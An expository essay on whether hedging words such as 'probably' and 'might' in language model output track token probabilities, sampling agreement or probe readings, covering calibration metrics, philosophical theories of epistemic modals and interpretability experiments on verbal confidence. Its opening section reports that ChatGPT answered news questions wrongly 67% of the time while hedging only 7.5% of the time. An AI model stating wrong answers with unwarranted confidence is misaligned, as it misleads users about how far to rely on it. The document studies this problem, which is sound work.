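# What Words Such as "Possibly", "Probably", "Believe" and "Know" Track in Language Models

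## The words, and what in a language model they could correspond to

Speakers use epistemic modals ("might", "must", "possibly", "probably") and attitude verbs ("believe", "think", "know", "doubt") to say how a claim relates to what somebody knows or thinks. Large language models use both kinds of word frequently, often about their own answers. When a person says that the capital of Australia is probably Canberra, listeners assume that the person has some confidence in the claim and that "probably" roughly indicates how much. It is much less clear what the word indicates when a model writes it. The word could reflect an internal estimate of some kind, be a habit of speech learned from human text, or correspond to nothing stable at all.

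The question matters in practice because people use these words to judge how far to rely on an answer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time but used a hedge such as "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses.

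### Two families of words

An epistemic modal expresses whether a claim is possible, probable or certain given some body of information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* compares this to a detective's case, in which any suspect the evidence has not excluded might be guilty, and the last remaining suspect must be. "Probably" falls between "might" and "must", and applies to claims that the information supports but does not guarantee. A model can use such a word about its own answer ("The battle possibly took place in 1302") or about somebody else's information ("For all Anna knows, the box might be empty").

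An attitude verb relates someone to a claim. That may be the model itself ("I believe the battle took place in 1302") or someone else ("Anna believes that the box is empty"). Unlike "believe", "know" is factive, meaning that whoever says Anna knows the box is empty also takes it to be empty.

To say correctly what Anna believes, a model has to track what she has seen in the story, and the text contains all of that information. To use "possibly" correctly about its own answer, the model needs some indication of how good that answer is, which the user's question does not normally provide. Words and phrases that signal how sure the speaker is, such as "I believe" but not "Anna believes", are called epistemic markers. Even among people, they are an imperfect guide to confidence, because speakers also hedge to be polite. For instance, someone who has no doubt that you misunderstood a paragraph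 may still say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", an example from Ulmer and colleagues.

### Senses of "possible"

"Possible" has several senses, and only one concerns information. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is epistemically possible if the information at hand does not rule it out. Sydney could have become the capital of Australia, since neither logic nor the laws of nature prevented it. But someone who has just looked up the capital cannot truly say that it might be Sydney.

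A claim can also be epistemically possible but mathematically impossible. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even integer greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Like other mathematical claims, it is usually thought to be necessarily true if true and necessarily false if false. A mathematician can still correctly say that it might be true and that it might be false, even though one of these is mathematically impossible.

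Epistemic possibility also varies from person to person. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who does not know her grandmother's itinerary can truly say that her grandmother is perhaps in Venezuela, while a cousin who has heard that the trip was cancelled cannot. Theories of modal meaning differ on whose information counts. When a language model writes such a sentence, the relevant information might be the prompt, what the model's parameters retain from training, or what the user knows.

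### "Probably Canberra"

In an invented example, a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model writes "probably Canberra". An experimenter takes three measurements. The model assigned the token "Canberra" a probability of 0.6. When the experimenter asks the same question 20 more times, 15 of the answers name Canberra. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property off the model's internal state, returns 0.8. The word "probably" could reflect one or more of these measurements, or none of them.

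A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. As Keeling and Street explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), the model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers refines these vectors using the surrounding tokens, and a final step converts the result into probabilities that sum to 1. To write text, the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

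So 0.6 is the probability of a word at one position, which may differ from the probability that the claim is true. If the other 0.4 went to "Sydney", that would suggest doubt, but it could also have gone to the first word of "the city of Canberra", which is the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about France, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are one answer in different tokens. Length also distorts the figure, since fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014, however reliable the model is on the facts. One remedy is to give the model the statement, ask "True or false?", and use the probability of "True".

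The model computed the 0.6 after it had written "probably", so the number cannot have prompted the word. If the hedge reflects anything about the answer, the model must have had some information about the answer before writing "probably". Work by Nakkiran and colleagues makes this plausible. They argue that models that have been trained on text but not yet tuned as assistants can often predict which answer they will give before they decide how to phrase it.

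The 15 out of 20 comes closer to measuring confidence in a claim, because the experimenter groups the answers by meaning rather than wording. Keeling and Street illustrate the method by asking who directed *Fight Club*. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, the method puts its confidence in Fincher at about 95%. If it names him in 40 and names Quentin Tarantino or Sofia Coppola in the rest, the figure is about 40%. Confidence estimated from how much a model's repeated answers agree is often called its intrinsic confidence.

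The confidence estimate depends on how one counts the sampled answers. Nakkiran and colleagues reduce every answer to a short standard form and take the share of the most common one, which gives Canberra 0.75. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, subtract from 1 the fraction of sampled responses that contradict the original sentence. If three of the five other answers name Sydney and two decline to answer, only three contradict "Canberra", and the confidence is 0.85. Twenty samples are also too few to reliably distinguish 0.75 from 0.6 or 0.8, because the standard error on 15 out of 20 is about 0.10.

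The 0.8 is the output of a probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, which are the vectors it computes at each layer. To build this probe, the experimenter would run the model on many questions, save the activation vector *h* at one layer for the last token of each question, and label each question by whether the model went on to answer it correctly. The experimenter would then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is high for the questions the model got right and low for the others, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the Australian question, the formula gives 0.8. The meaning of this number depends on the labels. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained their probes to predict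 whether ten sampled answers would disagree, so a reading of 0.8 from one of those probes would not directly measure correctness.

A listener could accept "probably" as a description of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.8, so this one case can't show which of the three measurements the word tracks. Finding out would take many questions on which the three numbers differ. If the model wrote "probably" wherever agreement was around 0.75 and "certainly" wherever it was near 1, regardless of the other two measurements, that would be a reason to say that the word tracks agreement. If it wrote "probably" when naming capital cities and never when answering sums, the word would look more like a habit.

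Ghosh and colleagues made roughly this comparison on five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but used verbal confidence (what a model answers when asked how sure it is) instead of spontaneous hedges. Agreement and probe readings correlated moderately in most of their tests. Verbal confidence was almost unrelated to either, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Even two measures of verbal confidence, a scale from 0 to 100 and a set of five verbal grades, correlated at only 0.126 for the same models and questions. These are small models from one family, and asking for a number may not elicit whatever produces an unprompted "probably". Still, the result shows that we can't assume any one of these quantities is a substitute for the others.

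### Calibration and faithfulness

Confidence statements can be judged by their calibration and their faithfulness. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the rate at which its answers are correct. For example, 45% of the answers it gives with 45% confidence are right. A model is faithful if the confidence it expresses matches its intrinsic confidence, whether or not its answers are correct. An early paper on faithfulness, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), compared the decisiveness of a model's wording with the consistency of its repeated answers, and found that the models of the time did poorly.

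A model can be calibrated without being faithful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a hypothetical model that is perfectly calibrated because it states a confidence of 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time. But if its repeated answers all agree on some questions and vary widely on others, its intrinsic confidence differs between questions, and the constant 0.6 fails to match it on nearly every one.

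A model's wording can also be faithful without being calibrated. Suppose a model writes "certainly Sydney" and names Sydney in all 20 of 20 further answers. The word matches the model's intrinsic confidence, but the answer is wrong. If the model is wrong on three in ten of the questions it answers this consistently, its "certainly" is faithful but badly overconfident.

Suppose that "probably" in "probably Canberra" stands for about 0.75. Then the model was faithful on this occasion, because 15 of its 20 answers were Canberra. One answer cannot show whether the model is calibrated. To test that, the experimenter would have to collect all the answers that the model marks with "probably" and check whether about three quarters of them are right.

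The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *N* answers into *B* bins by stated confidence, and compares accuracy with confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(*b*) is their average stated confidence. If a model gives ten answers, all at 90% confidence, and seven are correct, they fall into one bin with a gap of |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. If it gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and six are correct, the new bin has no gap and holds half of all the answers, so the ECE drops to 0.1.

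Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model which always states its own overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, although its statements don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure how well confidence separates the two, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

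The ten answers stated at 90% are all tied, so their AUROC is 0.5. If the model had instead stated 95% for the seven correct answers and 85% for the three wrong ones, the AUROC would be a perfect 1.0. With ten bins of equal width, however, the ECE would worsen from 0.2 to 0.29, because the wrong answers would be in their own bin, with a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of zero.

In real models too, how closely confidence matches accuracy doesn't determine how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports on Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. On clean images, its stated and internal confidence looked alike when plotted against accuracy, but stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and internal confidence 0.92. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence, once converted to probabilities,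 had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070 on the same 842 questions), largely because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. Agreement was about twice as good at separating the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.

Sampling agreement is also an imperfect guide to correctness. Yona and colleagues report that confidence signals usually have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In their simulation of a model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that agreement was reliably calibrated only when a model had no assistant training and answered without first reasoning step by step.

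### Information that a model has and information that it uses

Even if the probe in the Canberra example had an excellent AUROC, the model's use of "probably" might not depend on the information the probe extracts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that activations can hold information that later layers never use, such as leftovers from earlier processing. Researchers build the probe, and the model need not use its activations in the same way.

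The probe may also be detecting something other than confidence. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects which word is present. A confidence probe might similarly detect only that a question looks easy. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, eleven pairings of a model with a set of factual questions passed the checks. In nine of them, the probe at the first informative layer did no better than a classifier that saw only which words the question contained. The probes did beat that classifier at their best layers, so wording alone doesn't explain their performance. As a partial safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels, because a flexible classifier can find patterns in noise.

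Researchers intervene on a model to find out what it uses. In steering, they add a vector *v* to the activations while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. They often compute *v* by taking the average activation over examples of one behaviour, such as confident answers, and subtracting the average over examples of the opposite. The weights of a probe can also serve as *v*. If the answer stayed "Canberra" while "probably" changed to "certainly" as α rose and to "possibly" as it fell, then the direction *v* would influence the choice of word. It still might not be an estimate of confidence, since adding it might just raise the probability of the word "certainly". Barez and colleagues add that steering can disturb several things at once, and that a direction found on one set of inputs may fail on another.

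Activation patching uses activations that the model produced on a different input. The experimenter runs the model on a question that it answers with "certainly", such as the capital of France, saves the activations at some layer, and copies them into the run on Australia. If "probably" turns into "certainly", the copied activations were sufficient to produce the confident wording. Copying in the opposite direction, from Australia into the run on France, tests whether the original activations were necessary for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) separates these two tests because they can identify different parts of a model. Copying all the activations at a layer may carry over "Paris" along with the confidence. To avoid this, the experimenter can copy only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction.

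An experimenter can also delete that part and check whether the model stops producing "probably". If it does, and the deletion has left everything else intact, the model was using the information. If the model still produces the word, the experimenter learns little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

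## What possibility and probability words mean: three accounts

Interventions on a model's activations can show what its use of "probably" depends on. But to judge whether the model uses the word correctly, we need to know what the word means, and philosophers and linguists disagree. On the possible-worlds account, a sentence with "might" or "must" is true or false depending on which possibilities some body of information leaves open. On the threshold account, "probably" means that a claim's probability is above some threshold. On the expressivist account, a speaker who says "probably" expresses a degree of confidence without stating that she has it.

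An example can test all three accounts. Tom rolls a fair die under a cup and tells Ruth only that the number is even. Ruth says "It might be a six", "It must be even" and "It's probably more than three". Her remarks all seem right, and each account should explain why.

### What the information leaves open

The possible-worlds account grew out of the logic of knowledge and belief that Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962. The linguist Angelika Kratzer later developed it into the standard theory of modal words. A possible world is a complete way things could be. Let *R*(*w*) be the set of worlds compatible with the relevant information in world *w*. In its simplest form, the account is:

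$$\text{might } p \text{ is true at } w \iff p \text{ is true at some world in } R(w)$$

$$\text{must } p \text{ is true at } w \iff p \text{ is true at every world in } R(w)$$

Ruth's information leaves open worlds where the die shows two, four or six. "It might be a six" is true because the die shows six in at least one of these worlds, and "It must be even" is true because the number is even in all of them. "It might be a five" is false because the die shows five in none of them.

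It is harder to say when information rules something out. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holmes knows that Adler stole his pipe but has not yet concluded that somebody stole it. If a claim stays possible for Holmes until he knows its negation, it is still possible for him that nobody stole the pipe, which seems wrong. The definition above avoids this problem, because somebody stole the pipe in every world compatible with what Holmes knows. But it gives a bad result in mathematics. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, it is false in every world, so mathematicians who say that it might be true are mistaken. Probabilities don't help here, since a mathematical falsehood has a probability of 0.

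### Whose information counts

Suppose Tom has looked under the cup and seen that the die shows a two. When Ruth says "It might be a six", he answers "No, it can't be", and she replies "Then I was wrong". If only the speaker's information counted, Ruth's remark would have been true and she would have had no reason to take it back. One remedy is to count the combined information of speaker and audience, which makes her remark false.

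Whether a "might" claim is true may depend on more than a group's pooled information. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a salvage crew whose mate misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a closer look at the log would show that the ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Hacking judged that the mate had said something false, which suggests that information within easy reach sometimes counts too. But it can't always count, because a student in an exam can truly say that the answer might be "Gettier" even if the textbook at home rules it out.

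Eavesdroppers make the problem worse. Suppose Tom is hidden behind a door, taking no part in the conversation, and knows that it's a two. Ruth has reasoned well, yet Tom can't say "It's a two, but Ruth is right that it might be a six". If his information affected whether her claim is true, so would the information of anyone who ever considers the question. "It might be a six" would then be false whenever someone eventually finds out that it isn't a six, and Ruth could hardly ever risk saying it.

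Relativists, of whom John MacFarlane is the best known, conclude that the truth of such a sentence depends on who is assessing it. Ruth's remark is true relative to her information and false relative to Tom's, and it has no truth value apart from an assessor. This fits both of their judgements, but it means accepting that a single utterance can be true for one listener and false for another.

### Probability and "at least as likely as"

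The possible-worlds account as stated so far doesn't cover "It's probably more than three", because "more than three" is true in some of the open worlds and false in another. Kratzer added a ranking of worlds, from more to less normal, and used a rule from David Lewis to compare claims. Claim A is at least as likely as claim B if, for every world where B is true, some world where A is true ranks at least as high. "Probably A" means A is more likely than not-A.

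Nothing in Ruth's information favours two, four or six, so these worlds rank equally. The two-world ranks as high as the four-world and the six-world, so by Lewis's rule "two" is at least as likely as "four or six". The reverse also holds, so the claims are equally likely. "It's probably more than three" is therefore false on this account, although the number is more than three in two of the three open worlds.

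Seth Yalcin and Daniel Lassiter found several failures of this kind. *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals* (Holliday and Icard 2013) lists thirteen inferences that seem valid and three that seem invalid. Lewis's rule misclassifies two of the valid ones and all three of the invalid ones. The table shows four of these five failures.

| Inference | To a speaker's ear | Ranking with Lewis's rule | Probability |
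|---|---|---|---|
| A is at least as likely as B, and at least as likely as C. So A is at least as likely as "B or C". | invalid | valid | invalid |
| A is at least as likely as not-A. So A is at least as likely as any claim whatever. | invalid | valid | invalid |
| B is at least as likely as A, and A is probable. So B is probable. | valid | invalid | valid |
| "A without B" is more likely than a contradiction. So "A or B" is more likely than B. | valid | invalid | valid |

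The first row is the problem of comparing "two" with "four or six". An example of the third is a die that seldom lands on two but lands equally often on four and six. "Four or six" ranks above "two", so it is probable. By Lewis's rule, "four" is at least as likely as "four or six", because a four ranks as high as a six. But "four" is not probable, because "not four" includes six, which ranks just as high.

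Yalcin and Lassiter replaced the ranking with a probability measure *P*:

$$\text{probably } p \text{ is true} \iff P(p) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A is at least as likely as B if *P*(A) ≥ *P*(B). For Ruth, two, four and six each have a probability of 1/3, so "more than three" has a probability of 2/3 and her remark is true. All the verdicts in the table's last column follow from ordinary probability theory. The first row depends on additivity, the rule that the probabilities of claims that exclude each other add up. "Four or six" has a probability of 1/3 + 1/3, which is more than the 1/3 for "two".

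Kratzer later proposed ignoring the worlds that two claims share when comparing them. This makes "four or six" more likely than "six", but "two" and "four or six" share no worlds, so they still tie.

The main objection to the threshold account is that speakers may not need numbers. Holliday and Icard show that a weaker condition gives the right result on all sixteen inferences. It requires only that a comparison between two claims stay the same when what they have in common is removed. For example, "Brazil or Qatar will win the World Cup" is at least as likely as "the U.S. or Qatar will win" exactly when Brazil is at least as likely to win as the U.S. They also found a new way to derive such comparisons from a ranking of worlds. Defenders of probability can reply that "There is a 70% chance of rain" is difficult to interpret without numbers, though this doesn't show that "probably" on its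 own involves a number. The inferences rule out Lewis's rule, but they leave open whether a speaker who says "probably" has anything as precise as a probability.

It is also unclear whether thresholds suit "might" and "must". According to Holliday and Icard, Lassiter treats "might *p*" as true when the probability of *p* is above some threshold θ, and "must *p*" as true when it is above 1 − θ. If θ is 0.01, someone holding one of a million lottery tickets could not truly say that the ticket might win. A threshold of zero would allow that, but it would still exclude some events that can happen, such as a spinner stopping at one exact angle, which has a probability of 0. For this reason, Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, keeps a set of live possibilities separate from the probabilities.

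### Whether "must" is weaker than a plain statement

"It must be raining" often sounds less certain than "It is raining", even though "must *p*" should be a very strong claim if it means that *p* is true in every open world. Kratzer's ranking can explain this, because on her full theory "must *p*" only requires *p* to be true in the highest-ranked worlds. The actual world may rank lower, so "It must be raining" can be true on a dry day. Lassiter's threshold has the same consequence, since a claim with a probability of 0.99 can be false.

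Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies disagree. They hold that "must" is as strong as it looks, and that it also signals that the speaker inferred the claim rather than observed it. Suppose Ruth learns that the even number is neither two nor four. She says "Then it must be a six", and she has no doubt. If she had lifted the cup and seen the six, she would be just as confident, but "It must be a six" would be a strange remark because she would have observed the number rather than inferred it.

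Other uses fit a weak "must" better. Someone who notices that Julie's car is gone may say that she must have gone home, without having ruled out that she lent the car to a friend. Von Fintel and Gillies would have to say that the speaker is treating such alternatives as ruled out for the moment, or is overstating the case. If they are right about what "must" signals, the word in a model's answer may mark a claim as a conclusion, and readers should not treat it simply as a degree of confidence.

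### "It is raining and it might not be raining"

The most influential argument against the possible-worlds account starts from sentences such as "It is raining and it might not be raining", which Yalcin calls epistemic contradictions. They sound wrong, but so does "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining", which could easily be true. The sentence about not knowing is an example of G. E. Moore's paradox. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as knowing it, and here the speaker also denies knowing it. If "it might not be raining" means "for all I know, it isn't raining", the same explanation covers both sentences.

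Yalcin points out that the two sentences behave differently after "suppose". "Suppose it is raining and I do not know that it is raining" is a clear request, but it is hard to tell what one is supposed to imagine on hearing "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining". The same difference appears after "if". The explanation of Moore's paradox can't account for this, because supposing something isn't asserting it.

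The possible-worlds account predicts that both requests are fine. Say the die has landed on a six. Then "It's a six and it might not be a six" is true on that account, because Ruth's information doesn't rule out a two or a four. Such sentences can't simply be treated as contradictions, because in classical logic, if "It's not a six" and "It might be a six" could never be true together, "It might be a six" would imply that it is a six.

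Yalcin's solution, which uses a device from MacFarlane, is to evaluate a sentence relative to both a world *w* and a body of information *s*, which is a set of worlds. "Might *p*" is true if *p* is true at some world in *s*. The truth of a plain sentence such as "It's a six" depends only on *w*. The verb "suppose" replaces *s* with the set of worlds compatible with what one is supposing, and requires the supposed sentence to be true at every world in that set. So "Suppose it's a six and it might not be a six" can't be followed, because the set would have to contain only worlds with a six and also a world without one.

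Yalcin also changes what it means for a conclusion to follow, to avoid the result that "might" implies truth. A body of information accepts a sentence if the sentence is true in every one of its worlds, and a conclusion follows if every body of information that accepts the premises also accepts the conclusion. Ruth's three worlds accept "It might be a six" but not "It's a six", so the second doesn't follow from the first. "It's a six and it might not be a six" is a contradiction because no body of information accepts it.

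The proposal also makes better sense of Yalcin's remark about his guard dog, "Fido thinks there might be an intruder downstairs". On the possible-worlds account, this seems to attribute to Fido a belief about what his own beliefs leave open, which may be too sophisticated for a dog. Yalcin's account requires only that Fido's beliefs be compatible with there being an intruder downstairs.

Critics have attacked both the logic and the data. Schulz (2010), in *Epistemic modals and informational consequence*, objects that Yalcin's notion of consequence fails when people reason from premises they are unsure of. Normally, one should be at least as confident in what follows from a single premise as in the premise itself. In the die example, "It can't be a two" follows from "It's not a two" on Yalcin's definition, because any information that includes the premise rules out a two. Ruth is 2/3 confident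 that it's not a two, but she is certain that it might be, so she should have no confidence in the conclusion.

*Suppose Yalcin is wrong about epistemic modals* discusses Benjamin Schnieder's objection that "Suppose it might be raining" is odd on its own. Yalcin's account doesn't explain that, because a supposition can easily leave open the possibility of rain. In *Embedding Epistemic Modals*, Dorr and Hawthorne defend the orthodox view by offering an explanation of the "if" and "suppose" data on which "might" still concerns what some person or group knows. So the data alone don't settle the matter, but a defender of the possible-worlds account now needs an explanation that goes beyond Moore's paradox.

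### Expressing confidence without describing it

"Suppose it is not raining and it is probably raining" is as odd as the sentence with "might". To explain this, Yalcin replaces the set *s* with a probability measure and counts "probably *p*" as true relative to that measure if *P*(*p*) > 1/2. The threshold account uses the same formula, but the expressivist adds a view of what speakers do with it.

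In Yalcin's example, Cleopatra expresses a belief when she says that Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's, but she is talking about ships, not about her beliefs. If she says that it probably does, she expresses a credence above 1/2 and is still talking about ships. Ruth's "It's probably more than three" also expresses her credence without reporting it, whereas "My credence is about two thirds" would report it. The meaning of her "probably" sentence is a constraint on probability measures, and she can correctly say the sentence if her credences satisfy that constraint. Yalcin offers credence as one possible reading of his probabilities. On another, they measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim.

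Eric Swanson has also defended a theory on which modal sentences constrain credences. In Moss (2015), *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, the meaning of a sentence is a set of probability measures rather than a set of worlds, as in traditional theories. The meaning of "It's probably more than three" is the set of all measures that give "more than three" a probability above 1/2.

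Expressivism makes the disagreement between Ruth and Tom easier to understand. When Tom says "No, it can't be a six", he is refusing to leave a six open, and Ruth does the same once she hears what he saw. He isn't denying that her earlier information left it open, and nobody needs to work out whose information the sentence was about. But some modal sentences seem to report facts. "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease" sounds like a research finding rather than an expression of the speaker's state of mind. Yalcin replies that in such conversations people try to take for granted only what the experts know, so they judge the sentence by whether expert knowledge leaves the benefit open.

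Moss raises a different difficulty for Yalcin's 2007 theory, in which putting a second "might" or "probably" in front of the first doesn't change the meaning. In Moss's example, Eric has seen his son Liem on 800 days, and Liem wore a green shirt on 500 of them. Liem's friend Madeleine has seen him on 8 days, and he wore one on 5. Both have a credence of 0.625 that he is wearing green today. Eric can say that Liem is definitely likely to be wearing green, but Madeleine should instead say that it might be probable. The outer word ("definitely" or "might") seems to reflect how much evidence supports the credence and how easily new evidence would change it, which can differ between people with the same credence.

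Yalcin suggests that in such cases listeners silently switch to another body of information. Moss answers that it is hard to say which one. Eric's sentence can't be about objective chance, because Liem has already dressed and the chance is now 0 or 1. It also can't be about what the speaker's own evidence supports, because Madeleine knows that her evidence favours green and still can't say what Eric says.

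### Believing that probably *p*

If "probably" expresses a credence, then believing that it will probably rain should be the same as being fairly confident that it will rain. Moon (2018), in *A New Puzzle About Belief and Credence*, argues that this identification conflicts with two other plausible claims. The three are:

1. Someone believes that probably *p* if and only if she has a moderately high credence in *p*. "Might" and "definitely" work in the same way, with a credence above 0 and a credence of 1.
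2. Anyone who believes *p* has some credence in *p*.
3. It is possible to believe *p* without believing that probably *p*, that might *p*, that definitely *p*, or anything else of this form.

To support the third claim, Moon describes someone who wakes up thirsty at night and stumbles around the cat on the way to the bathroom. She believes the cat is there, but she doesn't seem to also believe that the cat is probably there, or definitely there. A deer that walks over to some alfalfa believes there is food, and it is even less plausible that the deer believes there is probably food. But the second claim implies that the deer has some credence that there is food, and the first then implies that it has the kind of belief that the third claim says it can lack.

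Each claim has opponents. One can deny that being confident of something is the same as believing that it is probable. An expressivist can reply that the deer does believe there is probably food, because on her view this belief requires only a credence. Moon prefers to give up the second claim, because it sounds wrong to call a deer confident that there is food. A creature could then have beliefs without having degrees of confidence. In the later *Credence*, Moon and Jackson (2020) argue that credences are a kind of belief, and that what someone believes determines the degree. This reverses the expressivist's order of explanation, because it makes "probably" part of what the person believes.

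### What correct use would take in a language model

Suppose again that a model has written "probably Canberra" about the capital of Australia, or "It might be Sydney". On the possible-worlds account, the "might" sentence is true if the relevant body of information leaves Sydney open. If that information is only the user's question, the sentence is true, but so is the same sentence about hundreds of other cities. If it is everything the model retains from training, the sentence is false if the model retains the right answer, even if it fails to retrieve it this time. The model would then be like the mate who misread the log. A relativist would say that the sentence is false for any user who can see the answer in an atlas.

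The threshold account requires the claim to have a probability above 1/2. If this is the probability of Canberra given the available evidence, "probably" can be true regardless of what happens inside the model. If it is the model's own probability, the model's figures must follow the rules of probability. For example, the figure for "Canberra or Sydney" should equal the sum of the figures for the two cities. Shares of sampled answers add up by construction, so 15 answers out of 20 for Canberra would count as a probability above 1/2. Figures from a model that judges each statement separately as true or false may well not add up. Inferences like those in the table are another check, and researchers have tested models on reasoning with modal words.

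On the expressivist account, the model must be in a state that the word can express, one that functions like a credence above 1/2 in Canberra. It need not represent or be able to report that state, any more than Fido needs beliefs about his beliefs. But the word presumably has to come from the state. A model might write "probably" before the name of every capital city because its training texts did, and be right three times in four. Its hedges would then be well calibrated without expressing any such state.

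## The view that confidence statements report an internal assessment

A generous view of a model's hedges is that the model assesses its own answer and its statements of confidence report the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents the best evidence for this view. The Google DeepMind group worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 62 layers.

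They showed the model a trivia question and the short answer it had given earlier, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The model had to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning first. Each phrase came with a range of probabilities, such as 0.9 to 1.0. The model had answered 77% of the questions correctly. Its ratings were informative but far from perfect, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an expected calibration error of 0.12.

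### Two questions about a rating

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, by looking back over the question and answer. Or it might assess every answer automatically and retrieve the stored result when someone asks. Similarly, a student asked after an exam how sure she is of an answer may go through it again, or she may remember feeling unsure when she wrote it.

Researchers can test whether a model forms a confidence signal before it is asked for a rating, because a transformer's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the prompt used for the ratings, a newline follows the answer, and the request for a rating comes after that, so the request can't affect the activations at the newline. If those activations carry a confidence signal and the rating depends on it, the model must have formed that signal without being asked.

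Neuroscientists debate what confidence measures in humans and animals, and a similar question arises about a language model's confidence ratings. On first-order accounts, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. For a language model, that signal would be the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a model would rate its answer "Canberra" highly because the word had a high probability. On second-order accounts, confidence comes from a separate evaluation that uses partly different information. After writing "Canberra", the model would check how well it fits the question, and could rate it low even if the word had a high probability.

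### Where the rating comes from

Kumaran and colleagues compared three positions in the prompt: the newline after the answer, the next token (a control), and the colon at the end, after which the model writes its rating.

They first steered the model with a vector, which they made by averaging the activations over 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average over 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding the vector at the newline raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the control token had no effect.

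In the patching experiment, they took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. This removed the information identifying the answer, and the model's ratings fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Restoring the final colon recovered almost all of it from about layer 30 onwards, as expected, because the model converts the activations there directly into the rating.

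Noising tests whether the model needs the activations at a position. The experimenters replaced them with their average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated answers, which removes information specific to the current answer. This disrupted some ratings at the newline, with the largest effect at layer 25. Disruption at the final colon began around layer 30, and there was none at the control token.

These results could also occur if the newline only carried information about what the answer was. To rule that out, Kumaran and colleagues copied the newline's activations from one trial into another. When a high-rated answer received activations from a low-rated one, its rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised low ratings. Both shifts were larger than those caused by swaps between two high-rated or two low-rated answers, which controlled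 for the disruption that any foreign activations would cause. The effect of swapping between high- and low-rated answers peaked at layer 26.

Interventions can also change a model's output just by putting the model into a state it never enters on its own. By one measure, the stronger steering pushed activations slightly outside their natural range, but it did the same at the control token, where the ratings didn't change.

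### From the answer to the rating

In each experiment, the newline had its effect several layers earlier than the final colon, which suggests that information moves from the newline to the colon. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an experimenter can block it between any two positions. Kumaran and colleagues did this with a shorter prompt that asked only for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the colon from attending to the newline changed up to 21% of the ratings, peaking at layers 30 to 36. Stopping it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking the control token did. Stopping the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. So the information seems to move from the answer's tokens to the newline, and then to the colon.

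The path is harder to trace with the full prompt. Blocking attention from the colon to the newline had no effect, probably because more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between them and can pass the information on. Blocking all attention to the answer changed 70% of the ratings, while blocking it from every position except the newline changed 40%.

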